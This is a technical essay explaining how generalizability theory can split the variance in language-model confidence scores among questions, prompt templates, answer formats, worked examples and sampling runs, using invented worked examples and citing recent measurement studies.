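# Splitting the variance in language model confidence: generalizability theory across questions, prompts and samples

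## Confidence scores and the idea of generalizability

Generalizability theory is a branch of measurement theory that divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. Psychologists developed it in the 1960s for educational and psychological tests, where a pupil's mark depends on the task and the teacher marking it as well as on the pupil. Confidence scores from language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) raise a similar problem. Users want a measure of how much to trust an answer, but the score they get depends partly on how they ask for it.

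Suppose someone asks a model whether the Danube is longer than the Dnieper, and the model correctly answers yes. One prompt then asks for the probability, from 0 to 100, that this answer is correct, and the model writes 95. A second prompt words the same request differently, and the model writes 80. A third puts two worked examples before the question, and the model writes 70. These figures are invented, but such variation is common. Neither the facts nor the model changed between prompts, so which of these numbers, if any, is the model's own confidence?

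One could report 95 because it came from the plainest prompt, though another user might find a different prompt plainer. One could also report the average, about 82, though the model never wrote that number. A sceptic might say that the model has no confidence as such, only responses to prompts. Three numbers for one question cannot settle the matter, because they do not show whether the differences between prompts are large or small compared with the differences between questions. If the same prompts return 30, 15 and 5 for a question about an obscure treaty, the model reports more confidence on the Danube question under every prompt. If they return 40, 90 and 85 instead, which question gets the higher score depends on the wording of the prompt.

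### Stated confidence, token confidence and credence

The numbers in the example are *stated confidences*. A stated confidence is the probability, or a label such as "very likely", that a model writes when asked how likely an answer is to be correct.

A *token confidence* is a score computed from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the tokens of an answer, regardless of what the model writes about its own certainty. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the example of the statement that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The investigator asks the model for "True" or "False" and reads off the probability of "True". They also describe a technique that counts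 answers. If a model names Fincher in 95 of 100 independent trials, the investigator infers a confidence of around 95%.

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition. Philosophers usually take credences to be real mental states that, together with what a person wants, explain what the person does. Stated and token confidences are recorded numbers that might be evidence of a credence, but inferring a credence from them requires an argument. *Are language models rational?* (2024) offers one. It concedes that the probabilities in a language model concern the next token and not strength of belief, but proposes reading the model's credence in a proposition from the probability of "yes" as the next token after a question asking whether the proposition is true. Keeling and Street are more doubtful. They find it plausible that models have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive and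 warn that the usual techniques may fail to track credences even if models have them. One can measure how a score varies without settling this dispute, and whether the stable part of the score is a credence is a separate question.

### Calibration, discrimination and reliability

A confidence score can be good or bad in several ways that are easy to confuse. Scores have good *calibration* when they match how often the answers are correct, so about 80% of the answers given a score of 80% are correct. They have good *discrimination* when correct answers score higher than incorrect ones. A model that gave 30% to every correct answer and 20% to every incorrect one would have perfect discrimination but terrible calibration, because answers with a score of 30% would always be correct.

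Confidence scores have *reliability* if they repeat when the way of asking changes. If a model gives 90 to the Danube question and 40 to the treaty question, and gives the same scores after the prompt is reworded, its scores are reliable over that change, though they may still be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on the evaluation of AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate.

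A larger simulation also shows that a score can have one of these properties and lack another. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. When they gave every answer a confidence of 0.5, which was also the expected rate of correct answers, the calibration error was zero, but the score separated right answers from wrong ones no better than a coin flip. Another simulated score did respectably on both measures even though it reported only how easy each question was and ignored the answer. Its calibration error was 0.01, and a randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time.

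Partly for this reason, Xia and colleagues propose testing separately for robustness, meaning that a score should stay stable when the prompt changes but its meaning does not. They report that their new measures are largely independent of the existing ones, so good calibration does not guarantee that a score will stay stable when the prompt is reworded.

Their measure of robustness also shows that the word "reliable" is ambiguous. The measure is based on how widely the scores for a question spread across prompts that lead to equivalent answers, and a smaller spread is better. A model that writes 99 for every question and every prompt would therefore get a perfect result, but nobody could use its scores to decide which answers to check. Generalizability theory treats reliability as a proportion, comparing the differences between questions with the differences that the way of asking introduces.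 The model that always writes 99 does not count as reliable in this sense, because its scores do not differ between questions.

### From one error to several

The older approach to reliability is classical test theory. It treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and an error, and the error is, in the words of Brennan, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, "single, undifferentiated". (NCME is the National Council on Measurement in Education, a professional body in the United States.)

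Suppose a school wants to measure how well its pupils write. Each pupil writes an essay on a task, and a rater marks it. A pupil who does badly on a task about sport might have done well on one about music, and a harsher rater might have given the same essay a lower mark. Classical theory puts all of this variation into a single error term, but some of it can end up in the true score instead. According to a Council of Europe text on language testing, a candidate who always meets a lenient teacher will have a higher "true score" than one who meets a harsh teacher.

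Using a single error term also leads to wrong predictions about how much a longer test would help. Brennan works through an imaginary writing test with three tasks and two raters, which has a reliability of 0.74. If the school set six tasks instead, the classical formula for lengthening a test predicts a reliability of 0.85, while generalizability theory predicts 0.82. The classical formula overestimates the reliability because it treats all of the error as shrinking when tasks are added. Some of the error comes from particular raters favouring particular pupils, and only adding raters can average that out.

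Generalizability theory replaces the single error with several, one for each source that the investigator can identify and vary. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, treat a 1963 article by Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser as the first on the theory. That article covered the case of one varying feature, and *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) extended the theory to several at once. *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues, 1972) gave the theory its first comprehensive treatment, after a pause in which Cronbach and Gleser helped other researchers apply it. Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, observe that most researchers date the theory from the 1972 book, although the research behind it belongs mainly to the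 1960s and one could argue for roots in the 1920s.

The theory also drops the classical assumption that parallel forms of a test have equal means. That assumption would make little sense for prompts, because two wordings of a request for confidence are not expected to produce the same average number. Gleser and colleagues require only that the investigator draw the tasks, raters or other circumstances at random from the set of interest. This requirement is weaker, but it is not trivial to meet for prompts, which researchers usually write by hand.

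### The vocabulary

The *object of measurement* is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish, which in the writing test is the pupils. A *facet* is a feature of the measurement that could have been different, and the values it can take are its *conditions*. Gleser and colleagues give the example of weighing a person. The facets are time, weighing machine and observer, and their conditions include eleven in the morning, the machine in Dr. King's office and Nurse Thompson, respectively.

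For confidence scores, the facets are features of the prompt and of how the model generates text. The *template* is the fixed wording into which the researcher inserts a question. The *answer format* is the form in which the model must give its confidence, such as a number from 0 to 100, a verbal label, or a choice to answer or pass. Worked examples in the prompt are another facet, as are *sampling runs*. A model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so two runs of the same prompt can differ by chance alone.

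An investigator has to decide which combinations of conditions would count as measuring the same thing. These combinations make up the *universe of admissible observations*, and different investigators may reasonably choose different ones. In Brennan's scenario, one researcher accepts as raters only college instructors with a doctorate in English, while another cares about high school teachers. A result about one set of raters may be of little interest to someone who works with the other.

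The *universe score* is the average score that an object of measurement would get across all the conditions to which the investigator wants to generalize. Shavelson and Webb quote the 1972 definition, which is roughly "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". They explain that generalizability theory uses universe scores instead of classical theory's true scores because one may generalize to different universes.

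This suggests treating the model's confidence on the Danube question as a universe score, which is its average confidence over all admissible ways of asking. None of the three reported values, 95, 80 and 70, is the universe score, and their average of 82 is only an estimate of it. The universe score for a single answer format is a different quantity from the universe score across formats, so "the model's own confidence" has no definite value until we specify which prompts are admissible. Once we do, we can estimate it.

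Estimation takes two kinds of study. A *G study* (for generalizability) collects scores under many conditions and estimates how much of the variance comes from each source, including combinations of sources, as when a template raises confidence for some questions and lowers it for others. A *D study* (for decision) uses those estimates to predict how dependable a planned measurement would be. In Brennan's imaginary G study, the variance from differences in tasks' average difficulty is three times the variance from differences in raters' average severity. The D study then shows that using more than three raters improves dependability very little, and that the school should add tasks instead.

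### Questions in the place of pupils

One feature of the application to confidence scores is likely to confuse readers who know educational testing. In a school test, the pupils are the object of measurement and the test items are a source of error, because a pupil may happen to get the one item he or she never studied. Most work on AI evaluation keeps these roles, with models in place of pupils. Stanford AIMS Lab, for instance, defines reliability as the share of variance due to genuine differences between models, and treats the choice of benchmark items as one of the things that can distort a ranking.

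For one model's confidence scores, the questions are the object of measurement. Variance between questions is what the scores should capture, because users need low scores to identify doubtful answers. The templates, answer formats, worked examples and sampling runs correspond to the items and raters in a school assessment.

The theory allows this. Shavelson and Webb describe a "principle of symmetry", due to Jean Cardinet, Yvan Tourneur and Linda Allal, which lets an investigator choose any facet of a design as the object of measurement. When the aim is to compare test items, differences between pupils become the error. Studies involving language models have already chosen different objects. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) measures combinations of an item and an observation, with the model and the prompt as facets. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*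 (2026) keeps people as the object but uses language models as raters, and pairs every model with every combination of template and answer format. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), the object is a model's profile of preferences across a set of outcomes. The concern there, similar to the one about the Danube, is that a measurement may describe the pairing of a model with an instrument rather than the model itself.

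| Setting | What the scores should tell apart | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| School writing test | Pupils | Tasks, raters |
| AI benchmark | Models | Items, prompts, judges |
| Depression ratings by language models | People under assessment | Models, templates, answer formats |
| Confidence scores from one model | Questions | Templates, answer formats, worked examples, sampling runs |

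No published study seems to cross all of the sources in the bottom row for confidence scores. The evidence on these sources comes from experiments that vary one or two at a time and from fuller decompositions of other kinds of model output.

Because questions are now the objects of measurement, putting more of them to the model does not make each confidence score more dependable. A longer school test is usually more reliable because each pupil's mark averages over more items, but here the questions take the place of the pupils. As the teaching slides in NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* point out, the number of objects of measurement does not enter the calculation of a D study. A thousand extra questions would give a better estimate of how much templates matter in general, but only asking about the Danube in more ways would make the score for the Danube question more dependable.

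## The variance model and how it is estimated

Whether it is worth asking a model about the Danube with more prompts depends on how much its confidence score varies from prompt to prompt. To measure this variation, generalizability theory treats each score as a sum of effects and estimates the variance of each effect.

### The score equation

Suppose a researcher puts every question to one model under every template and in every answer format, and takes several sampling runs from each prompt. The score of question i under template t and format f on run r is then

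X(itfr) = μ + ν(i) + ν(t) + ν(f) + ν(it) + ν(if) + ν(tf) + ν(itf) + ε(itfr)

The grand mean, μ, is the average score over all questions and all admissible prompts. Each ν is an effect that averages zero. The *main effect* ν(i) is question i's universe score minus the grand mean, and ν(t) is the corresponding difference for template t. The *interaction* ν(it) is what the combination of question i and template t adds beyond their two main effects. The residual, ε, is one run's score minus the average score of all possible runs from the same prompt.

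Brennan's instructional module gives a similar equation for pupils, essay tasks and raters. It has one term fewer because each rater marks each essay only once, so the three-way interaction can't be separated from leftover error. Here, repeated sampling runs let us separate the two. The model has no main effect for runs because the third run of one prompt does not correspond to the third run of another.

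If the effects are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores. These variances are the variance components.

| Component | What a large value means |
|---|---|
| Question, σ²(i) | Some questions get higher confidence than others, averaged over all templates and formats |
| Template, σ²(t) | Some templates produce higher confidence across all questions |
| Format, σ²(f) | Some formats produce higher confidence across all questions |
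| Question by template, σ²(it) | How the questions compare depends on the template |
| Question by format, σ²(if) | How the questions compare depends on the format |
| Template by format, σ²(tf) | A template raises confidence in one format but not in another, across all questions |
| Three-way, σ²(itf) | Some questions get unusual scores under particular pairings of template and format |
| Run, σ²(ε) | The same prompt produces different scores on different runs |

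### Shifting the scores and reordering the questions

An example with two questions and two templates shows the difference between the template component and the question-by-template component. The invented scores below are in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). A log-odds of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, 1 to about 73% and 2 to about 88%, and the scale has no upper or lower limit.

| | Danube, template A | Danube, template B | Treaty, template A | Treaty, template B |
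|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template shifts every score | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Template reorders the questions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the upper row, template A adds 1 to both scores. The Danube question leads by the same amount under each template, so the difference between templates is entirely a main effect. This effect matters to someone who acts on any answer above 80% confidence, but not to someone who checks the least confident answers first, because the ranking stays the same.

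In the lower row, the question that ranks higher under one template ranks lower under the other. Both templates average 1, so a researcher who compared only their averages would miss this effect of the wording. All of the variation is interaction between question and template, and neither template alone shows which question has the higher universe score.

A template that spreads the questions' scores further apart produces an interaction even if their order stays the same. Interactions also depend on the scale. Adding 1 in log-odds moves a score of 50% to 73% but a score of 88% only to 95%, so a pure main effect in log-odds looks like an interaction in percentage points.

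*Measured or Real?* (2026) shows why it helps to look at both levels and shifts in order, though it analyzes right and wrong answers rather than confidence scores. It records whether each of several language models answered 2,365 multiple-choice science questions correctly under 32 prompt configurations, which differed in wording, order of answer options and number of worked examples. One analysis splits the differences between the 32 average accuracies, which are main effects. Another treats the questions as the objects of measurement. A single configuration was a noisy measure of question difficulty for every model, even accurate ones, while the average over all 32 was reliable for every model that scored above chance.

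### Adding worked examples as a facet

Suppose the researcher also prepares several sets of worked examples (few-shot sets) and combines every set with every question, template and format. The equation then has 15 effects plus the residual: four main effects, six two-way interactions, four three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. With 50 questions, four templates, three formats, three few-shot sets and five runs of each combination, the study needs 9,000 scores.

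With only one run per prompt, this would fall to 1,800, but the four-way interaction could not be separated from the residual. *Knowledge without Wisdom* has this limitation. It crosses classroom transcripts, rating items, language models and prompts, with a single score for each combination, so one of its 15 components is partly interaction and partly noise.

Leaving out the higher-order interactions also simplifies the model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) keeps only the two-way interactions and lets a general error term absorb the rest, after finding that the three-way interactions it tested were statistically significant but negligible in size. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, however, the interaction of model, rating item and transcript accounts for 19% of the variance in error and the interaction of model,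 prompt and transcript for 14%, more than any main effect. Researchers should therefore estimate such terms before dropping them, at least in a pilot study.

### From mean squares to components

The effects cannot be observed directly, because nobody can average over every admissible prompt. The usual way to estimate their variances is analysis of variance, which computes a *mean square* for each source of variation. For a main effect, the mean square is the variance of a set of averages multiplied by the number of scores in each average.

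An invented G study has 50 questions, four templates, five runs of each prompt and a single answer format, so each question has 20 scores, measured in log-odds. If the 50 question averages have a variance of 1.5275, the mean square for questions is 20 times that, or 30.55.

The question component can't be read directly from 1.5275, because the question averages differ partly because the questions differ and partly because each average rests on only four templates and 20 runs. The textbook chapter by Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about estimates of models' abilities, where noise inflates the spread. The theory therefore expresses the average value of each mean square over many repetitions of the study, its *expected mean square*, in terms of the unknown components.

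| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 49 | 30.55 | σ²(ε) + 5σ²(it) + 20σ²(i) |
| Template | 3 | 40.05 | σ²(ε) + 5σ²(it) + 250σ²(t) |
| Question by template | 147 | 2.55 | σ²(ε) + 5σ²(it) |
| Run (residual) | 800 | 0.30 | σ²(ε) |

The multipliers count the scores that share an effect. Five runs share each combination of question and template, 20 scores share each question, and 250 scores share each template. Setting each mean square equal to its expected value and solving from the bottom up gives

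σ²(ε) = 0.30

σ²(it) = (2.55 − 0.30) / 5 = 0.45

σ²(t) = (40.05 − 2.55) / 250 = 0.15

σ²(i) = (30.55 − 2.55) / 20 = 1.40

Templates have the largest mean square but the smallest variance component. Each template average is based on 250 scores, so even modest differences between templates produce a large mean square. The template effect would look strong in a significance test, although the component for the question-by-template interaction is three times as large as the template component. Partly for this reason, generalizability theory emphasizes variance components over significance tests.

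If the grand mean is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%, a question whose universe score is one standard deviation above the mean gets about 90%, and one that is one standard deviation below gets about 45%. For templates, the corresponding figures are 80% and 65%. An interaction of one standard deviation moves a typical question to about 84% or 58% under a particular template, before adding the template's effect on all questions.

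The five runs let the researcher estimate the interaction separately from the residual. With a single run, the researcher could estimate only their sum, 0.75, and would not know whether to add templates or repeat the same prompt. This problem is especially serious when the model is asked to answer or pass. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that a single right or wrong answer behaves like a coin toss, with variance p(1−p) even when the underlying probability p never changes. A decision to pass is also binary, so one pass cannot show whether the template discouraged the model on that question or whether the model would have answered on the next run.

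### What a single format hides

The question component of 1.40 comes from a study that used only one format, say a number from 0 to 100, so it may not show how much the model's confidence differs between questions in general. Suppose a larger study adds other formats and finds the components in the middle column below, which are also invented.

| Source | Study with several formats | Where it appears in the one-format study |
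|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.00 | Question |
| Question by format | 0.40 | Question (total 1.40) |
| Template | 0.10 | Template |
| Template by format | 0.05 | Template (total 0.15) |
| Question by template | 0.30 | Question by template |
| Three-way | 0.15 | Question by template (total 0.45) |
| Run | 0.30 | Run (0.30) |
| Format | 0.20 | Nowhere, because it shifts every score equally |

The two studies are consistent because a researcher who uses only one format cannot distinguish questions that get high confidence in general from questions that get high confidence specifically in that format. Both effects raise a question's average, so the one-format study's estimate of 1.40 is the sum of the question variance (1.00) and the question-by-format variance (0.40). Almost 30% of the apparently stable variance between questions was therefore specific to the format. If the researcher knew every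 question's exact average in two different formats, the two sets of averages would correlate at only about 0.71, which is 1.00 divided by 1.40.

Format is a *hidden facet* here, a feature that could have varied but stayed the same throughout the study. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one" and analyzes it for essay tests with a single task. With only one task, the variance between pupils includes the interaction of pupil and task, which Brennan describes as almost always quite large, so the estimated error is too small and the estimated reliability too high.

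More data of the same kind does not help. Testing bodies sometimes cite high agreement between raters on many tests, each with a single essay task, as evidence that their scores are reliable. Brennan points out that each of these figures contains the same interaction, so averaging them does not remove it. Likewise, ten studies that each use one answer format could all find stable confidence scores without showing that the scores would stay stable if the format changed.

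A smaller supplementary study that puts the same questions to the model in at least two formats can give a rough estimate of how much of the 1.40 is due to the format. It need not include all 50 questions.

Studies of AI systems have hidden facets too. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, compares 24 configurations of an automated essay marker on essays by 300 candidates, but trains all of them with the same random seed. Some of the differences between candidates may therefore disappear with another seed. Gui states that the seed is not a facet in the study. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* lists three planned facets, including the deployment context, that had only one condition each. Confidence studies could also list what they held constant, since readers cannot otherwise know what the question component contains.

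### Random and fixed facets

A researcher can reasonably defend the 0.40 if the scores will only ever be used in the 0-to-100 format. This treats format as a *fixed* facet, one whose conditions are the only ones of interest. A facet is *random* if its conditions represent a larger set to which the researcher wants to generalize.

Huebner, Skar and Huang explain in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* that when a facet is fixed, the variance of its interaction with the object of measurement, divided by the number of conditions, moves from error into universe-score variance. For a single fixed format, the universe-score variance is 1.00 + 0.40 = 1.40. For the average of two fixed formats, it is 1.00 + 0.40/2 = 1.20. The study with a hidden facet also gives 1.40, but a researcher who deliberately fixes the format makes no claim about other formats.

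In their own example, two raters marked 419 pupils' texts on eight scales, such as spelling and organisation. One could see the eight scales as covering everything that matters about a text, or as a sample from the many scales experts might have written. The choice depends on what the scores are for and cannot be made from the data.

Fixing facets makes scores look more dependable, but at least one facet must be random. Brennan notes in an instructional module that if every facet were fixed, error would be zero by definition, which is absurd for any real measurement.

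For language models, Messing treats questions and wordings as random but temperature as fixed. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and researchers set it deliberately instead of drawing it from a population. Messing also treats the choice of model as fixed, because researchers usually pick models on purpose. By the same reasoning, answer formats would be fixed if only a handful were worth considering. Templates seem better suited to being a random facet, since one can reword a request in countless ways.

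### Crossed and nested designs

All the designs so far are *crossed*, meaning that every condition of one facet occurs with every condition of the others. In a *nested* design, each condition of one facet occurs with only one condition of another. Suppose a researcher writes four templates for the 0-to-100 format and four different ones for verbal labels. Templates are then nested in formats, and the researcher cannot tell whether a template produces high confidence in general or only in its own format. The template component merges with the template-by-format interaction, giving 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 in the example. The question-by-template component also merges with the three-way interaction, giving 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45.

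Altered prompts can also be nested within questions, as in *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive accuracy is to changes in the prompt. This suits alterations that depend on the text of the question, but it combines changes that lower accuracy on every question and changes that affect only some questions into one component. In the one-format example, this component would be 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.60.

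*Brittlebench* also assumes that differences between runs are negligible, because its models generate text almost deterministically, and so it describes its prompt component as an upper bound. With sampled text, the true prompt component could be far below that bound. In the example, a single run per prompt would give an estimate of 0.90, of which 0.30 is unrelated to the prompt.

A G study should use a crossed design where possible, because researchers can add together the variance components from crossed data to predict how a nested design would perform. If they have only nested data, they cannot recover the separate components.

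### Negative estimates and other methods

A variance cannot be negative, but subtracting mean squares can give a negative estimate. If the mean square for templates had been 1.80, the estimated template component would have been (1.80 − 2.55) / 250 = −0.003. This tends to happen when the true component is small or there are few conditions. Most researchers then report zero.

A variance component reported as zero may not actually be zero. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* estimated the variance due to stable differences between models for 15 outcomes. It got negative estimates for four of them, including the deletion of a model's weights, and set those to zero. The paper names the four outcomes and explains that the design could not separate the component from noise, so the models may still differ on them. Setting negative estimates to zero also makes estimates slightly too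 high on average, because it removes errors in only one direction.

*Restricted maximum likelihood* avoids negative variance estimates by considering only values of zero or more. Maximum likelihood chooses the variance components that make the observed scores most probable. Ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates variances because it treats estimated averages as if they were known exactly. The restricted form corrects for this, much as dividing by n − 1 instead of n does for a simple variance. Messing uses it through lmer, a function in the statistical language R, with a separate random term for each facet and interaction. When the data are complete and the mean squares give no negative estimates, both methods produce the same components.

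The main advantage of restricted maximum likelihood is that it can handle missing scores. A language model sometimes refuses to give a confidence or gives no usable number, and the simple formulas above need a score in every cell. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* had no usable score in 158 of 3,000 cells and dropped three of its eight models to obtain a complete table. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) left out a model because of a single missing combination. Restricted maximum likelihood would have let both keep the incomplete data. However, it assumes that whether a score is missing does not depend on what the score would have been. In the preference study, most of the missing scores came from two models, one of which often refused to answer. A model that refuses to state its confidence on hard questions would violate this assumption.

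The usual likelihood-ratio test assumes that the true value could lie on either side of the tested value, but a variance cannot be negative. Testing whether a component is zero therefore requires a different reference distribution, which Stanford AIMS Lab notes is an even mixture of two distributions. Using the standard one doubles the p-value, so the test may miss a real component.

*Bayesian estimation* starts from a prior distribution for each component and updates it with the data, giving a range of plausible values instead of a single number. *Knowledge without Wisdom* uses this method, with priors that favour small standard deviations but allow large ones. It also reports comparable estimates from restricted maximum likelihood, which suggests that the priors did not determine the main results.

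### Why three or four conditions are too few

None of these methods can make up for having too few conditions. In the invented one-format study, the template component is estimated from only four template averages, which give three degrees of freedom. The estimate is 0.15, but if the effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 2.2, so templates might matter very little or even more than the questions. With 20 templates and the same mean square, the interval would be about 0.08 to 0.33. Adding questions or runs instead of templates would hardly narrow the interval.

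The question-by-template interaction is estimated more precisely. It has 147 degrees of freedom, because each of the 50 questions provides information about it, and its interval is only about 0.35 to 0.59. But this calculation assumes that the four templates are typical. If one template in 20 scrambles the ranking of the questions by confidence, a study with four templates will probably miss it.

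Published estimates show the same pattern. *Knowledge without Wisdom* used 16 language models but only three prompts and four rating items.

| Facet | Conditions | Median share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 16 | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Rating item | 4 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.62 |
| Prompt | 3 | 0.02 | 0 to 0.58 |

The wide interval for prompts is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that prompts are brittle, meaning that a prompt can occasionally cause large errors. The interpretation may be true, but the interval for rating items is equally wide, and both facets have only a few conditions. Even if three prompts behaved alike, they would not rule out a fourth that behaves very differently. It is safer to conclude that we cannot tell from this study how much prompts matter on average.

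*Safety Under Scaffolding* compares five models across four benchmarks and four scaffolds, which are the software that surrounds a model and directs its work. It estimates that the generalizability coefficient, the share of variance that reflects stable differences between models, is 0.251. Repeatedly drawing sets of five from these models, with replacement, gives a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the safety scores could be almost useless for ranking the models or quite good.

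A resampling interval reflects only the uncertainty from whatever is resampled. In *Measured or Real?*, the number of worked examples explains 73% of the variance between prompt configurations for one small model (interval 69% to 76%), and the order of the answer options explains 46% for a larger model (interval 10% to 75%). Both intervals come from resampling the questions while keeping the same 32 configurations, so even the narrow one does not show how the result would change with other wordings or other worked examples.

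### When the study compares several models

So far there has been one model, and the questions were the objects of measurement. A study of several models adds an effect for model m and its interactions. With a single format, the equation becomes

X(mitr) = μ + ν(m) + ν(i) + ν(t) + ν(mi) + ν(mt) + ν(it) + ν(mit) + ε(mitr)

The purpose of the study determines which variance component counts as signal. If the researcher wants to compare how confident models are overall, the model is the object of measurement and σ²(m) is the signal. The interactions of model with question and template are error, because they make the ranking of models depend on the questions and templates in the study.

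If the researcher wants to know which questions a particular model is unusually confident about, the object of measurement is the model's profile over questions. The signal is then σ²(mi), which counted as error above. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the interaction of model and benchmark accounts for about 59% of the variance. An interaction this large undermines a single safety ranking, but it might be useful to someone who wants to know where each model is weak.

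The question effect, ν(i), is the same for all models and is high for questions on which every model is confident. In a study of one model, it can't be separated from ν(mi), so the question component of 1.40 includes both. This isn't a problem when the aim is to decide which of that model's answers to check. But the 1.40 shouldn't be attributed entirely to the model, since most of it might reflect questions that are easy for any model.

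The shared part of the variance was large in the preference study, which asked models about 15 outcomes through five instruments (different prompt formats for eliciting a preference). The variance component for outcomes, which all models share, was 0.188. The component for the interaction of model and outcome, which captures differences between models that hold across instruments, was only 0.028. The three-way interaction of model, instrument and outcome was 0.196, so most of what distinguished the models changed with the instrument.

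A study can also target the average score over a whole benchmark. Messing applies generalizability theory to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to measure how precisely a study estimates this average. Differences between questions then count as error, because another set of questions would give a different average. They account for about 80% of the variance of the estimate, while all the terms involving the prompt together account for less than 3%. These figures don't measure how stable the score for an individual question is.

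Researchers comparing models may also be tempted to standardise the scores so that each model has the same average and spread under each instrument. The preference study had to do this because its instruments used different units. Standardising forces the components for model, instrument and their interaction to zero, and the paper warns against treating these zeros as findings. In a study of confidence, standardising would remove differences in the models' overall confidence, including the difference between a cautious model and one that gives 95% to everything it writes.

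## Which changes of prompt count as asking the same thing

The researcher's choice of prompts partly determines how much a model's confidence seems to depend on the prompt. Near-identical rewordings will usually give a small template variance component, but adding one prompt that asks something else can make it large. The estimates therefore mean little until the researcher has defined the universe of admissible observations, including which prompts count as asking the same thing.

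Generalizability theory offers only a loose criterion. The admissible changes are those one could make "without making the score any less acceptable to the decision maker" (from the 1972 book, as quoted by Shavelson and Webb). We can be stricter for confidence scores, because confidence is always in some claim, given some information. Two prompts ask for the same confidence only if they share the same proposition (that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper), supply the same evidence about it, and have the model rate the same answer (here "yes").

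### Six changes to the Danube prompt

| Change | Example | Same proposition? | Same evidence? | Reason to answer differently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Probable" instead of "likely" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reordered sentence | "From 0 to 100" moves to the end | Yes | Yes | No |
| Persona | "You are a geographer" | Yes | Arguably | Possibly |
| Request to reason first | "Think it through, then give a number" | Yes | Disputable | Yes |
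| Hint about difficulty | "Most people get this wrong" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bet | "Win 20 points if the answer is correct, lose 80 if not" | Yes | Yes | No |

Synonyms are the safest change, but some dictionary synonyms change the question. "Bigger" cannot replace "longer" in a question about rivers, because one river can be bigger than another by carrying more water. Reordering a sentence is also harmless, but reordering the steps of the task changes what the model is asked to do. If it must state its confidence before it answers, it is rating an answer it has not yet written.

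A hint that most people get a question wrong is new evidence. It gives anyone a reason to be less sure of their own answer, so a model whose confidence drops from 95 to 80 after seeing it may be responding sensibly. Counting that drop as measurement error would be a mistake. A researcher who wants to study hints can treat them as a separate facet with two levels, hint and no hint.

A request to reason first is harder to classify. It adds no facts about rivers, but the model then gives its number after generating reasoning that may include a length it would not otherwise have used. Stanford AIMS Lab groups this request with changes to the answer format and the order of worked examples, as different ways of testing the same knowledge. That seems reasonable for a benchmark. For confidence, it depends on whether the researcher wants to measure the model's confidence before or after reasoning.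 The two need not agree, just as a person's first impression may differ from their view after ten minutes' work.

A persona must pass all three checks, but it can pass them and still be unsuitable. "You are a pupil who is bad at geography" contains no information about rivers, but it can lead the model to write the number such a pupil would give. The score then describes the imaginary pupil's confidence rather than the model's.

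The bet changes only the kind of reply. A model that maximises its expected points should accept if its confidence is above 80%, because it then gains points on average. But one bet shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below 80%, and the choice may also reflect caution about losses or have nothing to do with points. Bets belong in the universe only if the researcher admits other answer formats, which is a separate decision.

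### Why the answer must stay the same

In the Danube example, the model answered once and rated that same answer under every prompt. A researcher could instead have the model answer again under each template and rate the new answer.

Suppose that under every template the model gives the Danube a 70% chance of being the longer river and the Dnieper 30%. Half the templates lead it to answer "the Danube", with a confidence of 70, and the other half lead it to answer "the Dnieper", with a confidence of 30. In log-odds these scores are 0.85 and −0.85, which gives a variance of about 0.72. This is larger than the whole question-by-template component of 0.45 in the invented one-format study. All of this variance comes from the change of answer, since the probabilities are the same under every template, but the analysis would report it as instability in confidence.

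Letting the answer vary can also hide instability. A model that writes 90 after either answer looks consistent, but the two rivers cannot both have a 90% chance of being the longer one. Asking the model for its confidence in each answer under every template would expose the contradiction.

To keep the answer constant across prompts, the researcher should generate it once, insert the same text into every template and vary only the request for confidence. For token confidence, the researcher computes the probability of that text under each template. Every template should also introduce the answer in the same way, for example as the model's own earlier reply, because a model may rate its own answers differently from answers from another source.

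Xia and colleagues measure robustness by letting the answers vary and then comparing only the prompts that produced equivalent ones. This takes less work, but it discards the prompts under which the model changed its answer. Those prompts probably cluster on the questions where the model is least certain, so the remaining data could make its confidence look more stable than it is.

Some users care about the answer and the confidence together because their software requests both at once. They can measure how often the answer changes and, separately, how much the confidence in a given answer changes.

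### Whether the answer format may change

Messing requires all variants of a prompt to keep the same answer format, task, inserted content, level of reasoning and scoring method. This suits the purpose of finding the error in a score that a benchmark or annotation project will report in one format. Averaging over more wordings reduces the error due to wording. The scoring method is a deliberate choice whose effect does not average out, so Messing recommends reporting separately how sensitive the result is to it.

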